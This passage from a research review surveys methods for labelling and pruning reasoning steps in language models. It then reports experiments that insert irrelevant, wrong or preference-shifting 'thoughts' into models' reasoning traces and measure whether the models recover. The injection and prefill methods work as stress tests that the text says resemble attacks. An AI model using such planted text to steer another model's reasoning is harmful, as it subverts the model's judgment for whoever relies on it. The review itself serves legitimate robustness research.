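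Du and colleagues derive a formula that makes this clearer. Let π be the probability that the model writes this particular step next, and let Q′ be its average chance of success if it writes something else. The value before the step is a weighted average of the two cases:

V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′

Subtracting this from Q gives

A = Q − V = (1 − π)(Q − Q′)

The last factor, Q − Q′, is how much the model's chance of success drops if it writes something else. The advantage is this drop multiplied by the probability that the model would have written something else. Suppose the model writes the step 90% of the time. It succeeds 95% of the time when it does and 45% of the time when it doesn't. Replacing the step would lower the chance of success by 50 percentage points, but the step's advantage is only 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. That is below the threshold of 0.1, so the step counts as inconsequential.

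A judge that calls this step helpful is right about its role in the argument, even though a test based on advantage would count the label as a false positive. The low scores above therefore show that judges can't reliably tell which steps moved the model away from the outcome it was likely to reach, not that they are bad at recognizing necessary reasoning. This is a serious weakness when explaining why a model gave its answer, but it matters much less when checking whether a solution is complete.

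The formula is also hard to apply. Two sentences can express the same step in different words, so someone has to decide whether a differently worded sentence counts as a different step. For this reason, Du and colleagues didn't test the formula on real traces.

### Rollouts as labels of correctness

Developers also use rollouts instead of human judgments to label steps as correct or wrong. These labels depend only on Q, not on the advantage, so they are open to Pandit and colleagues' objection that they measure the chance of reaching the right answer after a step, not whether the step itself is correct.

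Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of label. They sampled eight continuations per step and, in one version, labelled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This rule is unreliable on hard problems. If the model has a 10% chance of finishing correctly after a sound step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labelled wrong. If it has the same chance of recovering from a false step, that step will be labelled correct 57% of the time.

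The researchers trained reward models on rollout labels, on labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and on human labels. The table shows the models' Balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH problems | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
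| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The model trained on rollout labels did best on easy problems and worst on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. This fits the arithmetic above, since rollouts often mislabel sound steps on hard problems.

Zhang and colleagues found that the judge and the rollouts agreed on the position of the error in about 40% of solutions. Training on only those solutions worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels and much better than training on all of the rollout labels. Combining the methods helped because each filtered out some of the other's mistakes, but it also discarded any case in which a correct step really was unlikely to lead to the right answer, or an incorrect step likely to.

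### Cutting off the end of a trace

Another way to measure whether steps matter is to remove them. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, define redundancy by cutting a trace short. They give the model the first k steps of its own trace, force it to stop thinking and have it answer at once. If k* is the smallest k that produces the right answer, and the full trace has N steps, the redundancy is

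ρ = 1 − k*/N

If the first 5 steps of a 20-step trace are enough to get the right answer, the trace's redundancy is 75%. Redundancy is defined only for traces that end in the right answer.

The researchers collected 1,880 such traces from four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and the test. In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. One problem asked for a + b if the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b. The first step established that x can be anything except zero, so a and b are both 0. The model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote 85 more steps, deriving the same result in other ways and discussing the logarithm's base. On a problem about converting between number bases, it needed all 45 steps.

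Redundancy fell as the problems became harder. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH-500, it went from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B.

These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning is useless. The shortest version tested contains one step, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model could have answered with no reasoning. If it could have, the result reflects the ease of the question more than the trace. A lucky early guess also counts, because the definition requires a correct answer at only one cut, even if the model would have answered wrongly with one more step.

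The result also depends on which model reads the shortened trace. Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, which had to work out the answer from the same opening steps. They didn't collect human judgments. The table shows the results for MATH-500, including how often the two models needed the same number of steps.

| Writer of the trace | Redundancy, writer answers | Redundancy, GPT-4o mini answers | Same number of steps needed |
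|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0% | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.0% | 60.2% | 13.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 52.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% |

The last figure comes from only 48 traces, but the gap in redundancy for that model is large on both tests. A step that the writer no longer needs may still be essential to another reader, so a judge could label a step helpful because the judge itself needs it, even though the writer does not.

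This redundancy can also be identified only in hindsight, since finding k* requires the right answer. Zhai and colleagues tried a simple rule that doesn't need the answer, which is to stop when two consecutive steps mention the same final number. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, this cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates intermediate results before it finishes. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes a more careful method, PUMA, which uses a small model to detect redundant steps. An off-the-shelf model that compared steps by similarity saved more tokens than the specially trained version but lost substantial accuracy. Changing its threshold didn't solve the problem, so similar wording is evidently a poor sign that a step can be removed.

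### Deleting one step at a time

Cutting off the end tests a whole block of steps. To test single steps, Zhai and colleagues deleted one at a time and had the model answer from the rest. The deletion changed the answer to a wrong one in 80 of 8,507 cases (0.9%) on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) on GSM8K.

Deleting a useful step may have no effect if another step repeats its content, so it doesn't follow that 99% of the steps are useless. If two steps both state that x = 7, either can be deleted, but not both. The later parts of a trace also tend to contain the result. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the trace was always enough to recover the answer. Deleting the step where the model first reached the answer will then have no effect, because the answer still appears later.

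Having the model rewrite everything after the deleted step avoids this problem. But according to *Thought Branches* (2025), models often regenerate the deleted idea, so a single removal can make an important sentence look unimportant. The paper proposes a stricter measure that compares answers only when the sentence's content is missing from the whole trace. The paper also counts how many times researchers have to intervene before the content stops coming back.

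People also find the effects of deletion hard to predict. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to identify which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the most popular choice was right only 42% of the time.

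One question concerns James, who runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was a filler sentence saying to break the problem down, though participants might reasonably choose the sentence that restates the problem, because it contains that number. Without the filler sentence, the model's next sentence began with the question of what to find first.

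A judge would have good reason to call that filler unhelpful, and removing it probably didn't change the final answer, since the problems were easy enough for both models to solve every time. Levy and colleagues measured only the effect on a later sentence, and that effect may just be the model saying the same things in a different order. But their result weakens one possible defence of automatic judges, that a careful human reader would have seen what the model was relying on.

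### Training a model to write fewer redundant steps

In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced redundancy by retraining the model. They then used judges to count the unhelpful steps that remained, not to choose which steps to remove.

The method starts with 16 traces for each of 9,967 mathematics problems. It compares steps across the traces and merges those with nearly the same meaning if swapping one for the other doesn't make the model less certain of the text. This produces a tree of possible routes through each problem. The researchers then trained the model to prefer correct routes that are short in both tokens and steps over routes that are much longer, or longer and wrong.

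For the evaluation, GPT-4o divided the new traces into steps. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ each labelled every step as valid, faulty, an invalid reflection or redundant, with up to three steps on either side as context. Each step received the majority label, and people reviewed cases with strong disagreement. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed with people, so the accuracy of the counts is unknown. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. The middle row shows a simpler method that trains the model to imitate its shortest correct traces.

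| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Steps per response | Faulty steps | Invalid reflections | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 4,621 | 146 | 102 | 124 | 132 |
| Shortest correct traces | 90.8% | 2,717 | 77 | 68 | 86 | 98 |
| ChainPrune | 93.0% | 2,643 | 72 | 43 | 47 | 45 |

ChainPrune cut response length by 43% without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but that is three problems out of 500 and may be chance. Across all the tests, the paper reports that correct answers used on average 28.1% fewer tokens and 26.8% fewer steps.

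The drop in the number of unhelpful steps overstates the improvement, because the traces also had about half as many steps in total. The number of redundant steps dropped by 66%. If the number of steps that the judges read fell in the same proportion as the total, the share of redundant steps dropped by about 31% and the share of faulty steps by only about 14%.

The comparison with the simpler method is more informative because the two methods produced responses of nearly the same length. Judges found more than twice as many redundant steps in the simpler method's responses, which were 2.2 points less accurate. This suggests that the labels capture something besides length, and that a model can lose useful reasoning while keeping much of the repetition. But the two methods also trained the model on different material, so the extra redundant steps may not have caused the lower accuracy. To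 find out, researchers would have to delete the steps labelled redundant from existing traces, delete the same number of steps labelled valid from copies of those traces, and compare the answers the model reaches from each.

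## The same thoughts inside a model's own reasoning

A model acting as a judge receives a thought and an instruction to assess it. When a model goes off course in its own reasoning, the faulty thought is already part of its trace, and it has no instruction to assess it. Yang and colleagues tested the same thoughts in both situations. As judges, the larger R1-Distill models they tested labelled irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but they often continued with those thoughts when they appeared at the start of their own reasoning.

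### Thought injection

The researchers placed a prepared thought directly after the marker that opens a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They left out the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model could still change course. For the baseline, the same model answered the same questions without an injected thought. A model that always recovered would score at least as well with the thought as without it.

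Larger models had higher baseline accuracy, but all four kinds of thought lowered every model's accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirected thoughts lowered it the most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which is equivalent to falling from 80% of questions correct to about 6%.

The losses from incorrect thoughts are not very surprising, since the same models missed many of these errors when acting as judges. But difficulty in spotting the fault can't explain the losses from irrelevant thoughts.

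The full-length versions are a harsh test because most already contain a final answer, and a model that has reached an answer normally stops reasoning and reports it. The first 10% of a thought rarely contains an answer, so it shows more clearly whether a model will return to the question.

### Short irrelevant thoughts and model size

The smallest R1-Distill model, despite its lower baseline, scored 1.3 times as high as the largest when the first 10% of an irrelevant thought was injected. This pattern, in which larger models in a family do worse, is called inverse scaling. Yang and colleagues found similar trends in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. Among the R1-Distill models, the trend was weaker when a third or two thirds of the thought was injected, and size made little difference with the full thought.

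The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70B model with short irrelevant thoughts. In only 16 of the 30 successes, the model recognized during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question and abandoned the thought. In 9, it returned to the right question only in its final response. In the other 5, it got the right answer by luck, for instance on multiple-choice questions.

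In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued the injected line of thought. In the other 2, it returned to the question but made a mistake. Although 29 of the 30 failures contained at least one self-check, the checks stayed within the wrong line of reasoning. For example, a model that should be working on a polynomial might reconsider whether plants make sugar or oxygen without returning to the polynomial. Counting how often "wait" appears in a trace is therefore a poor way to measure self-correction.

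Errors can spread similarly without any injection. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition mathematics. Errors often began early and grew through later steps that were consistent with one another.

### Prompts to think again

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of encouraging the models to recover. Adding an instruction to spot and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the injected thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full misdirected thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Even so, accuracy with incorrect and full misdirected thoughts reached at most about half the baseline, and larger models still recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant thoughts.

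The cue may help most with these two kinds because it stops the model from simply reporting the answer it has just read. The model can then find the error when it rechecks an incorrect solution, but if the solution is irrelevant, it may only confirm that the answer is correct for a different question.

Warnings also had mixed effects in an earlier test of altered calculations. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) took correct traces by DeepSeek-R1, changed digits in the results and gave the traces to five reasoning models. In one trace, the product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991 was changed from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. The user's message included the altered trace as the model's "previous thought", so each model began its reasoning afresh and could have ignored the trace.

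On word problems with one altered digit, models scored 0.5 if they always kept the right digit and 1 if they always adopted the wrong one. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.5. o1's average is about a third of the way from 0.5 to 1, so it adopted the wrong digit about a third of the time.

The researchers then told the models that the trace contained errors and that they should ignore it. DeepSeek-R1 still adopted the wrong digit in about two thirds of cases, and Kimi k1.5 and Doubao in all of them. For o3-mini, the share rose from none to half. The test had only six word problems, so one or two problems can change these shares a lot. Still, the models had shown they could solve these problems, and a direct warning often wasn't enough to make them rely on their own calculation.

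### Faults inserted partway through a trace

A larger study found much better recovery. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) started with correct traces by nine open models. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text before the cut in one of seven ways. Six of these affected only the latest step, for example by adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact, or replacing the step with the opening of an unrelated trace. The model that had written the trace then continued it eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

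Most models recovered from the changes nearly every time. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more damage than late ones. In one case, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was working on a problem about a two-digit number when the researchers inserted an opening about bias in machine learning. The model continued with an example about facial recognition before writing that it had gone "off track" and returning to the number problem.

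The researchers criticize Yang and colleagues' design as less realistic because it uses none of the model's own reasoning and resembles an attack. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict how models handle their own mistakes. It matters less for models that use tools while they reason, since their reasoning can include text from web pages or program output.

The designs also differ in how easily a model can recover. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, and each trace contained some correct work on the right problem before the fault. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the trace contained only the injected thought, so the model had to return to the question in the prompt.

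Even in the newer study, models sometimes failed to recover from early unrelated openings. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening at the 10% point raised the recovery rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points, which means the rate without it was at most 79.5%. For a wrong step at the same point, the gain was only 0.9 points. Recovery also took extra text, as an unrelated opening lengthened the traces of four R1-Distill models by 21 to 32% on average, and those of the smallest by 146%.

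Models often recover from planted faults, but they may not usually recover from their own. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied naturally occurring failures and found that reasoning models recovered from 23.0% of them on a set of visual puzzles. Ordinary instruction-tuned models recovered less often than reasoning models on the puzzles, but more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. Natural failures tend to occur on problems that are hard for the model, while von Recum and colleagues planted faults in problems the model could already solve.

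### Longer distractions and help from other models

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) used longer distractions. They kept between 0 and 80% of a model's correct trace, then added the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for a different question. The table shows how often models still reached the right answer on questions that all of them normally solved. The benchmark column gives each model's ordinary accuracy on a broader set of mathematics problems.

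| Model | Mathematics benchmarks | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1% | 85.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
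| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 46.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 43.0% |

Across all the models, average recovery was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. AM-Thinking-32B, the best model at mathematics, recovered only a third of the time in that subject, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always did. In the table, larger OpenThinker3 and Qwen3 models recovered less often, but the 7B version recovered most often of the three R1-Distill-Qwen models. One exception outside the table is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which recovered 87.8% of the time in mathematics, slightly more often than Qwen3-8B. Models within a family can also differ in training as well as size. Qwen3-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the outputs of larger ones.

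These studies suggest that inverse scaling is common when a model is given a long passage of reasoning about another question. It doesn't extend to all faults, since larger models recovered better from the single altered steps in von Recum and colleagues' study.

Li and Goyal also tested whether models could use good reasoning from a stronger model. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its trace with part of the stronger model's reasoning. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that the models in this test had in common. So a model may gain little from a good opening even if it follows a bad one, though some of these problems may have been too hard even with this help.

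### Recovery that the trace doesn't show

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting its reasoning trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three R1-Distill models and Qwen3-4B. In one grade-school problem, the R1-Distill 32B model carried the error through its reasoning to an answer of $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18, in its final response.

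In 55 to 78% of cases on grade-school problems, the R1-Distill models' reasoning ended with a wrong result but their response was right. These models openly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of those from MATH-500.

The researchers tested whether the models had ignored the trace and solved the problem again in the response. They hid the question in one test and made the response begin by referring to the earlier thinking in another. The pattern persisted in both, so ignoring the trace is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without injected errors, a wrong trace led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of problems.

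This fits Yang and colleagues' reading of the 70B model's successes, where 9 of the 30 recoveries came only in the response. A test that scores final answers counts these 9 as recoveries, although the model never abandoned the bad thought in its trace. A judge that labels such a trace wrong is correct about the reasoning, even though the final answer is right.

### Did the models fail because nobody asked?

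Two results count against the simplest explanation for the gap between labelling and recovery, which is that a judge has to assess the thought while a model solving a problem doesn't. If that explained the gap, asking the model to check its reasoning should close it, but Yang and colleagues' instruction barely helped and Cui and colleagues' warnings had a limited effect.

But the judges answered a narrow question about a thought in front of them. The solving model was given a general instruction to look for mistakes, and that instruction came before the thought. The failed traces already contained self-checks but lacked a check against the original question.

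Where a request appears also seems to matter. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's failed reasoning traces at ten points, inserted text and let the model continue. Inserting "Wait", "turtle" or an instruction to try another way inside the trace gave about the same success rate as inserting nothing. The same texts worked substantially better as a new message from the user.

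The researchers built a correction method on this result, using a small trained network to choose where to cut the trace. Across four models and six mathematics tests, it raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. Some of the gain probably came from finishing within the token limit, which had ended many traces early, because the new message asked for a concise solution. When the researchers doubled the limit, the method's lead over the best alternative shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9. Still, an external request after the faulty text seems more effective than the same words inside the trace.

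### Did they treat the text as their own?

Another explanation is that models are less critical of text in their own turn. If so, they should correct an error in a user's message but accept the same error in their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this directly by changing only who appeared to have made the error. The measure, called the blind spot, is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

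The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. If a model with a blind spot of that size reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors, it would do so after only about 28% of its own. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends, based on this finding, reviewing a model's output in a separate session, where it arrives as outside material.

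But reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On grade-school problems, R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer 91.6% of the time when an error was presented as its own and 88.9% when it was presented as the user's. The same model very often stuck with irrelevant thoughts in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Authorship therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause there, although it might matter more for an irrelevant thought than for an arithmetic error.

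Some models can also recognize that text isn't theirs and still follow it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted reasoning in favour of the option it normally rejected. When asked afterwards, the model identified about 35% of these insertions as not its own, and it never flagged its own text as inserted. It moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases.

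In 25% of trials, the model resisted the insertion without identifying it as foreign, and in 11% it identified the insertion but still followed it. Across the models in the study, the correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it was only 0.08. If models followed the text mainly because they treated it as their own, the correlation should be higher. This evidence is indirect, though, because the model was asked about authorship after it had continued the text. The test also concerned preferences, and the inserted "reasoning" was in Claude's visible reply, not its hidden trace.

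### Is injected text too unlike the training data?

Models may also fail because they have had little practice at recovering from such text. If so, recovery should depend more on a model's training than on how many problems it can solve, and practice should improve it. Li and Goyal found large differences in recovery between equally capable models, which fits the first prediction. They also found that models trained on another model's traces inherited its poor recovery, even when every trace was correct.

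The second prediction also has good support. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces containing errors and corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that models trained to continue from the openings of failed attempts recovered better from misleading starts. Li and Goyal found that reinforcement learning could improve recovery even after training on examples had stopped helping.

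The simplest form of this explanation, however, predicts that the strangest text does the most harm. Von Recum and colleagues inserted random characters and passages from Wikipedia, and most models still recovered. Li and Goyal's distractions, by contrast, caused many failures even though they were in the model's own style.

A more plausible explanation is that an irrelevant thought looks too much like a normal trace. Traces usually open by restating the question, so continuing from the opening is almost always right. Training rarely includes openings that don't match the question. This would explain why unrelated openings do the most damage early on and why later self-checks stay within the wrong problem. Random characters don't suggest another problem to solve, so models recover from them more easily.

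Larger models might have learned this habit more thoroughly, which would help explain the inverse scaling, but nobody has shown that they have. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants predict the next token more confidently after their own text than after another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, so larger models respond more strongly to where text came from. But they are less certain after another model's text, which if anything should make it easier for them to change direction.

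To test the three explanations directly, researchers could inject the same irrelevant thought in different setups. They could add the judge's exact question inside the trace, put that question in a new user message, or move the thought itself into the user's message. Repeating the test after training the model on mismatched openings would show how much practice helps. None of these studies runs this test, and none repeats Yang and colleagues' experiment with all four kinds of thought on a model released in 2026. Only the developers of the leading closed models could properly run such an experiment on them.
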